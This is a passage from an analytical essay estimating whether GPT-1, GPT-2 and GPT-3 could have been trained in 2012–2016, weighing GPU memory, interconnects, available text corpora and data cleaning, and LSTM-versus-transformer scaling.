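There is decent evidence for 30% utilisation. AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, according to OpenAI's survey, which counted them directly from the network. Two GTX 580s, the card in question, could have done 1.5 × 10¹⁸ in five and a half days at top speed, so utilisation was about 31%. The same comparison gives 30% for a 2014 Google translation system that used LSTMs on eight cards, and about 60% for Baidu's speech recognizer Deep Speech 2, whose programmers put more work into speed.

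A transformer might have used the processor more efficiently than AlexNet did, because most of its work is multiplying dense matrices. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) reports that an overclocked GTX 580 reached 1.2 × 10¹² operations a second when multiplying dense matrices with tuned library code. The team's first program for a network in which each unit connects only to a small patch of the image reached 0.3 × 10¹² on cards capable of more than 10¹². AlexNet's convolutions also needed special code, which Krizhevsky wrote himself.

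Nearly all of a transformer's arithmetic is dense matrix multiplication. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives a formula in which comparing queries with keys and computing the weighted sum of values takes s/6h as much work as the rest of a layer, where s is the length of the passage and h is the width of the layer. For GPT-1 that is 512/(6 × 768), or 11%, and these steps are also matrix multiplications. The fast library code of 2012 therefore suited a transformer better than it suited the networks people were training at the time. The smaller steps, such as softmax and layer normalization, would have needed some custom code because they mostly move numbers in and out of memory.

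### Three gigabytes of memory

Krizhevsky and colleagues had to split AlexNet's 60 million parameters over two GTX 580s, even though they used the larger version of the card, with 3 gigabytes of memory. They wrote that memory and the training time they were willing to tolerate limited the size of the network. GPT-1 has almost twice as many parameters as AlexNet.

Training with Adam takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 4 for the parameter, 4 for its gradient, and 4 for each of Adam's two running averages. For GPT-1 this comes to 1.9 gigabytes, which leaves 1.1 gigabytes on a 3-gigabyte card for the intermediate results needed to compute the gradient. The attention weights for a single passage take up 150 megabytes (12 layers × 12 heads × 512 × 512 numbers), and the rest of the network produces several times that. One passage at a time would probably just fit, so a cluster of 64 cards could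 process a batch of 64 passages, one per card.

The larger models don't fit on one card. GPT-2 needs 24 gigabytes before processing any text, which would fill eight GTX 580s. The K40 has 12 gigabytes, so GPT-2 would have needed at least three of those. NVIDIA's *MegatronLM* puts the limit for a single card at about a billion parameters, and that was for the cards of 2019. Lambda's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* calculates that GPT-3's parameters alone take up 700 gigabytes. Gradients and averages bring the total to 2.8 terabytes, so a single copy would have needed more than 900 GTX 580s.

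Later chips reduce these sizes by working with 16-bit numbers, which take half the space of 32-bit numbers and can be multiplied much faster. The GTX 580 and the K40 have no fast 16-bit arithmetic. This would have hurt a GPT-3 project badly, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on NVIDIA's V100, a 2017 card with special units for 16-bit matrix multiplication. It doesn't change the estimate for GPT-1, because the 12 × 10¹² operations a second in OpenAI's own calculation are 32-bit.

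### The links between cards

Suppose 64 cards each hold a complete copy of GPT-1 and process one passage, an arrangement called data parallelism. Each card does 6 × 117 million × 512, or 3.6 × 10¹¹, operations, which takes 0.76 seconds at 30% utilisation. The cards must then add up their gradients so that every copy makes the same adjustment.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, derive the minimum traffic for this step. Adding up one number across N cards and returning the total to all of them requires each card to receive an average of 2(N − 1)/N numbers, which is nearly two when N is large. GPT-1's gradient is 117 million numbers of 4 bytes each, or 0.47 gigabytes, so each card must receive nearly twice that on average.

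Ordinary gigabit Ethernet carries 0.125 gigabytes a second, so the exchange takes about seven seconds after every 0.76 seconds of computing, and training takes ten months instead of one. Coates and colleagues had the same problem in 2013. Their cards could compute a gradient for one image in milliseconds, but copying a gigabyte of parameters over Ethernet took at least eight seconds. They bought InfiniBand, a network for supercomputers that carries up to 7 gigabytes a second. With four cards per server and one combined gradient leaving each server, InfiniBand cuts GPT-1's exchange to about an eighth of a second, plus a similar amount inside the server. Training then takes five or six weeks.

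So the network connecting the cards mattered more than the choice of card, and researchers could buy a suitable one in 2012. Bigger batches also help, because the cards then exchange gradients less often. GPT-2's batches had 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, sixteen times as much text as GPT-1's. On 270 GTX 580s, computing one batch of that size takes 37 seconds, and exchanging the gradients over InfiniBand takes less than two.

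### Splitting a model that doesn't fit

For GPT-2, the bigger problem is spreading one copy of the model over many cards. With GTX 580s, a reasonable choice is 16 cards per copy, each holding three of the 48 layers. If the whole batch moves from card to card as a block, 15 of the 16 cards are idle at any moment. If the program instead feeds in one passage at a time, each card can start on the next passage as soon as it has sent the previous one on.

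270 cards can hold 17 copies of the model, so each copy gets about 30 of the 512 passages in a batch. The last passage finishes after 45 steps, and each card is busy for only 30 of them, so it sits idle a third of the time. The program also has to keep intermediate results for many passages at once, which don't fit in 3 gigabytes. It can discard most of them and recompute them for the gradient, but each update then takes the work of four forward passes instead of three. The 2021 Megatron-LM formula includes that extra pass. Together, the idle time and the repeated work double the number of cards needed, from 270 to about 540.

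GPT-3 would also have required tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrices across many cards so that they share each multiplication. The cards then have to communicate several times within every layer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph credit the practical techniques for training at large scale to papers published between 2019 and 2024.

Researchers were already splitting networks across processors in 2012. AlexNet's two graphics cards each held half the network and exchanged results only at certain layers. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes DistBelief, Google's training software, which split models over as many as 144 machines. But splitting was hard when every unit in one layer connected to every unit in the next, as in a transformer's feed-forward parts. A speech network of that kind, with 42 million parameters, ran fastest on eight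 machines, where it was only 2.2 times as fast as on one, and adding more machines slowed it down. An image network with 1.7 billion parameters and only local connections ran 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one.

To train GPT-1, the laboratory would have needed only methods that existed in 2012. For GPT-2, good engineers could probably have worked out how to arrange the processors as an assembly line in a few months. For GPT-3, the laboratory would have had to invent many of the distributed training methods that the field developed over the following decade.

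### What laboratories actually ran

Google and others used this much computing on single projects, though not at the start of the period. Most figures in the table come from OpenAI's survey, whose estimates are meant to be accurate within a factor of two or three.

| Run | Year | Machine | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 2 GTX 580s, 5 to 6 days | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1/165 |
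| Google, LSTM translation | 2014 | 8 K20s, 10 days | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 1/10 |
| Baidu, Deep Speech 2 | 2015 | 16 Titan Xs, 5 days | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 1/4 |
| Google, translation system | 2016 | 96 K80s, 6 days | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 times |
| Google, Xception (images) | 2016 | 60 K80s, 30 days | 4 × 10²⁰ | 5 times |
| Google, architecture search | 2016 | 800 K40s, 28 days | 2 × 10²¹ | 25 times |

The table omits two earlier projects that used more hardware than AlexNet. DistBelief's best-known experiment, which learned to recognize cats in images from YouTube, used 16,000 processor cores in 1,000 machines for a few days. If each core had a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second and achieved 17% of it, OpenAI's usual assumption for such processors, the same machines could have done GPT-1's arithmetic in about 17 days. In practice it would have taken longer because of the communication problems that Dean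 and colleagues describe.

The cluster that Coates and colleagues built at Stanford in 2013, five years before GPT-1, comes closest to what that model needed. It had 64 GTX 680s in 16 servers with InfiniBand, and it trained an image network with 11 billion parameters in a few days. Each card did about 10¹² operations a second with well-tuned code. At half that speed, the cluster would have trained GPT-1 in 30 days. The Register (2013) reported that Google's equipment cost around $1 million and the Stanford approach around $20,000. The $20,000 more plausibly covers the three-machine version, which could train a network with a billion parameters, because 64 graphics cards alone would have cost about that much.

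The Stanford group's 11-billion-parameter network used each parameter far less often in training than a language model does, so it needed much less arithmetic per parameter. Its size therefore doesn't show that the group was close to training a GPT-3. The group also used strict model parallelism, with all cards working on different parts of the same images. This was practical because processing each patch of an image required little data from neighboring patches.

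Google's translation system is the best comparison, because it was a language project and the company considered it worth the expense. According to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), the basic English-French model took around six days to train on 96 K80s, and further refinement took three. The software ran 12 copies of the model at once, each spread over eight processors with one LSTM layer on each. A layer could begin before the layer below it had finished, as on an assembly line. This limited the team to one layer that read the sentence in both directions, because the layers above such a layer can't start until it has finished.

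Vaswani and colleagues list the training compute of that system as 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than GPT-1's 8 × 10¹⁹. Their figure equals 96 processors × 6 days × 2.8 × 10¹² operations a second, so it leaves out the refinement. It is also uncertain because a K80 card contains two separate chips, and Google may have been counting chips rather than cards. At a third of top speed, 96 chips would have performed 7 × 10¹⁹ operations in the six days and 10²⁰ in all nine, while 96 cards would have performed 2 × 10²⁰ in nine days. All three totals are close to GPT-1's or above it.

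Google got its best results by combining eight such models, which took a total of 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, as much as GPT-2. The version for the public probably took more. Google's own collections of translated text were 100 to 1,000 times the size of the public dataset, and OpenAI guesses from this that the production model took 79 petaflop/s-days, or 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. That guess could easily be wrong by a factor of three either way, but even the low end is more than GPT-2 took.

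So by 2016, training a GPT-1 or a GPT-2 would have cost no more than one company would spend on a product it believed in. The architecture search is weaker evidence of this, since it used its computing on 12,800 small networks that never had to exchange gradients. But it shows that one research project could have 800 K40s for a month. At 30% utilisation, those cards could have done GPT-2's arithmetic in 12 days and GPT-3's in ten years.

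In 2012, however, hardly anyone was set up for such work. According to OpenAI's survey, most large results from 2012 to 2014 came from training on one to eight graphics cards, because software for using more was uncommon, and took at most 0.1 petaflop/s-days of computing. From 2014 to 2016, the largest runs used 10 to 100 cards and took 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days. GPT-1 took 0.96, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. To train it in 2012, a laboratory would have had to do about ten times as much computing as its most ambitious peers, with software it had written itself.

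### Epoch AI's 16 million cards

Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, estimate that with no limit on spending, a training run using only GTX 580s could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. That is about 300 times the compute used to train GPT-3, and they describe it as enough for a model as big as GPT-4. The run would have needed 16 million cards. At around $300 each, the cards alone would have cost about $5 billion, compared with some $400 million for the cards on which OpenAI trained GPT-4.

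The simulator searches for the best way to divide the work and estimates how long the cards spend computing, moving data and waiting. The best plan it found for this run uses 1,024 copies of the model, with each copy cut into 32 groups of layers and each multiplication spread over 512 cards, for a total of 16.8 million cards. The plan relies on techniques for splitting models that the field perfected years after 2012.

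Erdil and Besiroglu mark several of their inputs as speculative. They assume that a card can reach 85% of its rated speed when it doesn't have to wait for data, that each matrix multiplication has a fixed delay of 22.5 millionths of a second, and that a message between cards takes 5 millionths. Their assumed speed for links between machines, 1 gigabyte a second per card, is better supported, because the Stanford cluster's InfiniBand would have provided about that much with eight cards sharing a connection.

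The 85% has a limited effect, because the rounded totals imply that the cards achieve about half their rated speed overall. At 30% of rated speed, the same run would need 27 million cards. The assumption of ideal conditions is a bigger problem. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, whose model the simulator uses, leave out parts of the attention calculation and expect real runs to do worse than their results. If each of the 16 million cards lasted five years on average, one would fail every ten seconds. The cards would draw up to 244 watts each, or 3.9 gigawatts in total, which is roughly the output of four nuclear reactors.

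Nobody could have carried out this run in 2012, and Erdil and Besiroglu explicitly set cost aside. Their result is useful mainly as an upper limit. It suggests that any hard limit imposed by slow links and small memories was far above GPT-3, and further still above GPT-1, which used less than a millionth of the simulated run's arithmetic. The obstacles at that scale were money, electricity and know-how.

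### Which model in which year

If it had known the recipe in advance, a well-run laboratory could have trained GPT-1 in 2012. The 67 cards would have cost about $20,000 at $300 each, and the servers and InfiniBand network probably more than that. Skilled people would have needed several months to write the software. At 10% utilisation the job would have required 200 cards, which a company could still have afforded, so this conclusion doesn't depend on the exact assumptions. In 2013 a group at Stanford owned nearly the right cluster, and by 2014 about 25 K40s would have sufficed, each with enough memory for several passages at once. In 2016 it would have been an ordinary project, taking six weeks on a single machine with eight P100s, like the one Vaswani and colleagues used for the transformer.

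In 2012, only a supercomputer center or a very large company could have trained GPT-2. It would have required a training system that nobody had built and more than 500 gaming cards, or about 1,600 at 10% utilisation. I think the realistic date is 2014 or 2015, after the K40 had brought 12 gigabytes of memory per card, and only at a company like Google. By late 2016, Google had many times the number of cards needed.

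GPT-3 was out of practical reach for the whole period. Training it on Titan at 30% utilisation would have taken five and a half months if splitting the model lost no time, and so probably closer to a year. Titan also served scientists from many fields. In 2016, training GPT-3 would still have taken 14,000 P100s three months by the simplest count. CSET's *AI and Compute* puts the training compute of one of the largest models of 2020 at 600,000 times AlexNet's, which matches GPT-3. Even the highest estimate for Google's 2016 translation system is less than a tenth of what GPT-3 needed.

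## Was there enough text to train on?

By 2013, anyone with a small cluster could have collected enough text for GPT-1 or GPT-2, and Google probably had enough for GPT-3 in 2007. Cleaning the text was harder, but poor cleaning mostly makes training less efficient, so it would have required more computing without making the project impossible.

OpenAI estimated GPT-1's book collection at 5 gigabytes, but it may have been slightly smaller, because OpenAI's *Better language models* says that GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training data were more than ten times GPT-1's. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, count about 9 billion tokens in a public copy of GPT-2's dataset. With 10²¹ FLOP, a model with GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters can train on about 110 billion tokens, so GPT-2 would have gone through its text about twelve times.

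For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from web crawls of 2016 to 2019 and kept 570 gigabytes, about 410 billion tokens. They added books, Wikipedia and an expanded set of pages linked from Reddit. Training covered less than half of the crawled text but went over Wikipedia 3.4 times. Of the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 was trained on, about 240 billion were new text and the rest were repeats.

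### What existed, and who could get it

*All Our N-gram are Belong to You* (Franz and Brants, 2006) announced that Google had counted word sequences in a trillion words of text, when such work usually relied on a few billion words at most. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) trained language models on up to two trillion tokens. These models were tables of short word sequences, called n-grams, with up to 300 billion entries. The Common Crawl figure below comes from *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl* (Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen, 2014), and the Wikipedia figure is a rough estimate from its number of articles.

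| Text | Date | Size | Available to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's web text | 2007 | 2 trillion tokens | Google |
| English Wikipedia | 2012 | about 2 billion tokens | anyone |
| Common Crawl, English, without duplicate lines | 2012–2013 | 975 billion tokens | anyone |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | 2013 | 0.8 billion words | anyone |
| BooksCorpus | 2015 | about 1.25 billion tokens | researchers |

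Google published counts from its trillion words but did not release the text. The counts covered sequences of at most five words and excluded any that appeared fewer than 40 times. Nobody could have trained a GPT on them, because a GPT learns from passages hundreds of tokens long. Microsoft offered a web service that returned the probabilities of word sequences, but in a first experiment Buck and colleagues sent it so many queries that it went down several times.

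Outsiders could use Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes copies of web pages. Buck and colleagues downloaded 8.1 billion of its pages and processed them on a small cluster, which yielded 5.65 terabytes of English, 140 times as much text as GPT-2 was trained on. An n-gram model built from it had a perplexity of 59 on news articles (lower is better), compared with 94 for a combination of the cleaner English collections then in use. In French, where the crawl had far less text, its perplexity was 66, compared with 62 for the cleaner collections.

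The processed text would have been a poor choice for training a GPT, however. To find duplicates, the team sorted lines into groups by a numerical fingerprint, which scattered the lines of each page. This is harmless when counting five-word sequences, but it destroys the longer passages that a GPT needs. The One Billion Word Benchmark has a similar problem because its sentences were shuffled. GPT-2 later did worse on this benchmark than the best earlier model, with a perplexity of 42 against 22, and Radford and colleagues attribute this partly to the shuffling. But Common Crawl's original files kept each page whole, so a laboratory could have gone back to them and removed the duplicates without changing the order of the lines.

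BooksCorpus came out in 2015, but a laboratory could have built something similar earlier. Project Gutenberg had around 40,000 free books in 2012. At a few hundred kilobytes each, they come to more than 10 gigabytes, twice what GPT-1 used, though most of the books are in the English of a century ago.

### GPT-2's filter and the supply of votes

Radford and colleagues rejected Common Crawl for GPT-2 because too many of its pages were unintelligible. Instead, they used Reddit, where people post links and vote them up or down, and took every page linked in a post with a score of at least 3. This came to 45 million links posted up to December 2017. After extracting the text and removing duplicates and Wikipedia pages, they had 8 million documents. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* describes a public copy made in much the same way, with 8,013,769 documents and, like the original, 40 gigabytes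 of text.

This method gets human judgement of web pages for free, but only after people have voted for years. Hugging Face's *Arctic Shift Reddit Archive* counts about 60 million posts up to the end of 2012. It has no counts for 2014 to 2016, but it does list the sizes of the files. The 10.4 million posts of November 2017 probably took up about 2.2 gigabytes, judging by the months on either side, or 210 bytes each. At that rate there were about 230 million posts by the end of 2015 and 460 million by the end of 2017. These totals may be a little high, since *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020) counts 652 million up to April 2019, but the proportions should be about right. If the amount of usable text grew in line with the number of posts, the filter would have produced:

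| End of | Reddit posts | Text from GPT-2's filter |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4 million | 0.3 GB |
| 2012 | 60 million | 5 GB |
| 2015 | 230 million | 20 GB |
| 2017 | 460 million | 40 GB (actual) |

The estimate for 2012 is probably low. *Evolution of Reddit* (Singer, Flöck and colleagues, 2014) found that most posts linked to outside text until mid-2009, but by the end of 2012, 27% of all posts linked to the image site Imgur. Many old pages had also disappeared by the time OpenAI tried to download them. However, early Reddit had fewer voters, so fewer posts would have reached a score of 3. Even if the true figure is double the estimate, it is only a quarter of what GPT-2 used.

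The votes also covered a narrower range of subjects. *Retracing the evolution of Reddit through post data* (Olson, 2013) describes Reddit's content from 2006 to 2008 as mostly programming, science, politics, entertainment and gaming. GPT-2 got some of its ability from the variety of its training text, which included stray French sentences followed by their English translations.

Singer and colleagues downloaded every Reddit post from 2008 to 2012, with its votes, through the site's public interface, so an outsider could have collected the votes. But a GPT-2 project relying on Reddit alone would have had an eighth as much text in 2012 as GPT-2 had, and half as much in 2015. With the 20 gigabytes available in 2015, the same training run would have gone through the text about 24 times instead of 12.

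### What cleaning is worth

In the English part of the crawl that Buck and colleagues used, the line "Add to" appeared 1.37 billion times and "Unblock User" 712 million times. Removing repeated lines cut the English data by about 80%. Training on a repeated token takes as much computation as training on a new one, so without this step about four fifths of the training compute would go to repeated lines, and training would keep pushing the model towards reproducing menus and copyright notices.

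Researchers already knew how to do part of the cleaning. Selecting English text and removing duplicates left Buck and colleagues with 15% of the raw text. A decade later, the first cleaning stage for *Dolma* (2024), a public training dataset, did nearly the same thing and kept 16%.

Later researchers got much better at choosing which of the remaining pages to train on. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, measured how much this matters by training identical models on different datasets. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and took 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. They scored each model by its average over 22 tests, scaled so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100.

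| Dataset | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2019 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama | 2023 | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | 36.9 |
| DataComp-LM's own | 2024 | 44.1 |

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) translate such differences into training compute in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They interpret the comparison as showing that most older web datasets differ by at most a factor of three, with a claimed tenfold gain for the best new one. In much smaller runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, Patel and Han found that switching from the copy of GPT-2's dataset to a 2025 dataset helped as much as using 12 times the compute, a larger gain than they measured from newer model designs.

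A researcher in 2012 could have used Wikipedia in place of Reddit to filter web pages, but had no good substitute for the newest filters. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to pick out pages resembling a set of good examples. The resulting dataset scored 34.7 when the examples were pages linked from Reddit and 35.7 when they were Wikipedia articles. Neither beat RefinedWeb, whose makers used fixed rules and removed duplicates. The best classifier produced a dataset that scored 41.0, but it learned partly from chatbot-written examples, which nobody had in 2012.

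The classifier needed nothing new, since it uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words. In 2010, Robert Moore and William Lewis at Microsoft had published a related method, which selects sentences that are more probable under a model of good text than under a model of general text. PageRank, Google's ranking of pages by their links, would have been less useful. In a smaller test, keeping only the top 20% of pages by PageRank lowered the score from 27.5 to 26.1.

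Separating a page's text from its code made a bigger difference. In another of the smaller tests, text extracted by a good program scored 24.1, while Common Crawl's ready-made text files scored 20.7. Buck and colleagues used such ready-made files because they didn't think processing the original pages was worth the computing it would take.

All these models were far larger than GPT-1, and small models seem to need clean text more. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little training compute, but the best with models of at least 330 million parameters and many passes over the data, because strict filtering had left so little to learn from. They estimate that for the whole crawl, about 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered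 text might start to give better results at around 10³⁰ FLOP, a billion times the compute used to train GPT-2.

A laboratory in 2012 had plenty of text and little computing, so it would have needed a filter, though not a perfect one. Mohri and colleagues added pages with their words in random order to the training data, in some runs several times as many as the real pages. The scrambled pages hurt a model with 15 million parameters however long it was trained, but a model with 330 million eventually did better with them than without them in most cases.

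### Was text the limit for any of the three?

Enough text to train GPT-1 was available throughout 2012 to 2016. Wikipedia or old books alone would have supplied it, and both were clean. Their style would have been narrower than that of BooksCorpus, the book collection GPT-1 was trained on, but BooksCorpus was hardly representative either, because it contained so much romance and fantasy.

GPT-2 needed only 0.7% of the English text that Buck and colleagues extracted, so there was enough text from 2013 onward. It is less certain that the text was good enough. If the factor of three between older datasets is a fair guide, training on text cleaned with 2013 methods might have taken three times as much computing. By the simple count, a three-month run would then have needed 300 K40 cards instead of 100, which Google could still have afforded in 2014 or 2015. A smaller laboratory might have had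 to wait another year or two.

It is less clear that anyone outside a search company had enough text for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues kept about 1.3% of their crawl. Buck and colleagues started with 38.7 terabytes, and the same share of that is about 490 gigabytes, or some 120 billion tokens. Training on 300 billion tokens would have taken two and a half passes through this text. That is tolerable, since in earlier work cited by Mohri and colleagues, repetition became much less useful only after about four passes. A looser filter would have provided more text, and later crawls added billions of pages. Google had two trillion tokens in 2007, and even if 80% of them were duplicates, 400 billion would have remained. So for GPT-3, computing power was a much bigger problem than text.

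In 2005, BlueGene/L could have done GPT-2's arithmetic in a few months, and by August 2006 Google had a trillion words of text. Even if four fifths were duplicates, the remaining 200 billion words would have been more than 20 times what GPT-2 used. A reader of dynomight's essay doubted that there was enough text in 2005, because GPT-2's came from Reddit. Reddit would have been useless for selecting text then, since the archive has only about 5,400 posts from that year, but Google's text did not depend on it.

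Without Google's help, a laboratory would have had to download the pages itself, since Common Crawl didn't exist yet. Buck and colleagues got about 700 bytes of new English text from each page they processed. At that rate, 40 gigabytes would have required nearly 60 million pages. Google's founders had collected 24 million pages by 1998, while they were students at Stanford, so an organization that could pay $290 million for BlueGene/L could have downloaded 60 million pages in 2005.

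## Would LSTM networks have been enough without the transformer?

By 2016, an LSTM could probably have done much of what GPT-1 did in 2018, though less well, judging by models that Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI trained between 2016 and 2018. But later measurements of how fast LSTMs and transformers improve with more training compute indicate that scaling a plain LSTM up to something like GPT-3 would probably have cost far too much.

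### What LSTM language models could do

Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, published the shuffled news sentences that became a standard test for language models. A table of five-word sequences had a perplexity of 67.6 on it. By early 2016 the best single model had reached 51.3. Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, lowered that to 30.0 at Google, mostly by making the LSTM larger:

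| LSTM | Parameters in the LSTM layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 512 units | 2.4 million | 54.1 |
| 1,024 units | 4.7 million | 48.2 |
| 2,048 units | 9.4 million | 43.7 |
| two layers of 8,192 units | 151 million | 30.6 |

Computing the input vectors from each word's spelling lowered the last figure to 30.0, and averaging ten LSTMs with an older kind of model gave 23.7. The 2,048-unit LSTM beat the previous record after two hours of training on 32 K40 cards. The best model took three weeks to train and was as large as would fit in a card's memory.

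Google later measured the two-layer model running at 1.09 × 10¹² operations per second on each card and taking 59 hours to make ten passes over the text. The published result took a hundred passes, so training used about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Google had therefore used nearly as much computing on an LSTM language model as OpenAI used on GPT-1 more than two years later, which was 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The result was much less useful than GPT-1, partly because the shuffled text contained no long passages. The program traced the gradient back over only 20 words. Most of the model's billion parameters were in the table that turned its output into probabilities for 793,471 different words. Its generated sentences read like news, though one mentioned a "Hever Castle on Long Beach".

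Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, got better results with much less arithmetic. They placed a layer of up to thousands of small feed-forward networks, called experts, between two LSTM layers. A gating network chooses about four experts for each word, so the model can hold billions of parameters but use only a few million of them at a time. One version reached a perplexity of 28.0 after 47 hours on 32 K40 GPUs, or about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a ninth of what the two-layer LSTM had needed to reach 30.6. On 100 billion words of Google News, a version with 69 billion parameters scored 28.9, while a plain LSTM with nearly the same arithmetic per word scored 47.0.

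LSTM language models were therefore still improving quickly in January 2017, five months before the transformer. However, the new gains came from the experts, a part of the network that isn't recurrent. After an LSTM layer has processed the words in order, the experts process them all at once, as a transformer's feed-forward layers do. Shazeer and colleagues suspected that experts inside the recurrence would work even better, but those experts could not have processed all the words at once.

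Processing text in order did not slow these models down much. The plain LSTMs in the comparison ran at 25 to 30% of a K40's top speed, about the same utilisation as AlexNet, because the program could process many short sentences in parallel.

OpenAI had more trouble with longer passages. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM, with one layer of 4,096 units, to predict Amazon product reviews one byte (roughly one character) at a time. Training took about a month on four Titan X cards. It involved a million updates, each on stretches of 256 bytes, so the network had to take 256 million steps in sequence, at about a hundredth of a second each. The network had some 82 million parameters, and training it used about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a fifth of GPT-1's total. Four such cards, each capable of about 11 × 10¹²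 operations a second, could have done seven times as much computation in a month.

The model was surprisingly good at judging whether a review was positive. Radford and colleagues left its parameters unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its memory. The classifier was right on 91.8% of sentences in a standard set of film reviews, beating the record of 90.2% held by a combination of 30 models. With only a few dozen labelled examples, it matched several older systems trained on thousands. One of the 4,096 numbers in the memory carried nearly all the information about whether a review was positive. On another set of film reviews, using that number alone gave 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all of them together. Holding the number at a high value made the model write favorable reviews, and holding it at a low value produced unfavorable ones.

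The same model did poorly outside its subject. On reviews of local businesses, its accuracy rose by only a little over one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. With all of the examples, it was slightly less accurate than a classifier that counts short word sequences. Radford and colleagues called this a "capacity ceiling" and suggested a larger model, a better architecture and more varied text, and Radford's next language model was GPT-1.

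Two LSTM projects became generally useful before GPT-1. In January 2018, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder released ULMFiT, which fine-tuned a whole LSTM language model for text classification, as GPT-1 later did with a transformer. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced ELMo in February in *Deep contextualized word representations*. They halved the dimensions of Google's best 2016 LSTM and trained the smaller model for ten passes over the billion-word news text. One part of the model predicted the next word and the other part the previous one. They then fed the model's internal vectors into existing programs for six tasks, and each program beat the best published result. On a test of questions about Wikipedia passages, the score rose from 81.1 to 85.8, above the previous record of 84.4.

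Training ELMo took about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the rule of thumb for training compute, leaving out the output table. That is one eighteenth of GPT-1's total. At 30% utilisation, four GTX 580 gaming cards from 2010 could have done it in a month. A card with 3 gigabytes of memory could not have held the output table for 793,000 words, so the model would have needed a smaller vocabulary or subword tokens. The LSTM dates from 1997. Someone who knew in 2012 that pretraining would help could probably have built a weaker ELMo that year, without attention, although several of the programs that ELMo improved did not exist yet.

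### A near tie in 2018

Two months after GPT-1, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) compared LSTMs with a transformer on the same four tasks in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*. They trained each network on the billion-word news text in both directions and used its vectors in a program for each task. The first column shows the same programs with ordinary word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every sentence.

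| | Word vectors | LSTM, 2 layers | LSTM, 4 layers | Transformer, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the layers | – | 76 million | 151 million | 38 million |
| Perplexity | – | 39.7 | 37.5 | 40.7 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 77.0 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 79.4 |
| Who did what to whom? | 81.4 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.1 |
| Sentence structure | 91.8 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Names of people and places | 89.9 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 91.1 |
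| Time for one sentence | – | 44 ms | 85 ms | 12 ms |

The LSTMs did best on every task, but they beat the transformer by at most 0.7 points. Pretraining mattered more than the choice of network, since even the transformer's vectors beat ordinary word vectors by 1.2 to 2.7 points. The transformer was half the size of the smaller LSTM and more than three times as fast, though part of that speed came from better-optimized code.

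OpenAI's comparison from that June looks worse for the LSTM, which trailed the transformer by an average of 5.6 points after the same pretraining and fine-tuning. However, OpenAI used long passages from books, while the news test consists of separate sentences averaging about 28 words. An LSTM can carry a subject or a tense across that distance without much loss.

Kaplan and colleagues found the same pattern in 2020. They trained LSTMs and transformers on web pages in stretches of 1,024 tokens and measured the loss at each position. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a stretch as well as transformers with the same number of parameters, but they predicted later tokens less well, as one would expect from their fixed-size memory.

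### Why the gap grows with compute

Kaplan's team compared networks of equal size, so their results don't show how much extra computing an LSTM would need to match a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues measured this in experiments they published in 2025 and have since revised. They trained both kinds of network on web text and tuned the step size separately for each. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million.

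No model can predict text perfectly, because even a perfect one could not know what a writer will say next. Gundlach and colleagues put this unavoidable part of the loss at 1.9 and fitted the rest with a simple formula:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, A is a constant, and α is the scaling exponent, which determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows. The fitted exponent was 0.093 for the transformers and 0.067 for the LSTMs.

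The small difference between the exponents matters more as the loss falls. Suppose each network has a loss of 3.4 above the floor and we want to reduce it to 2.5, a factor of 1.36. The transformer needs 1.36^(1/0.093), or 27 times as much compute as before, and the LSTM needs 1.36^(1/0.067), or 98 times as much. The LSTM already needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute at 3.4, so at 2.5 it needs 7.9 × 98/27, or about 28.5 times, close to the 29 that Gundlach and colleagues report.

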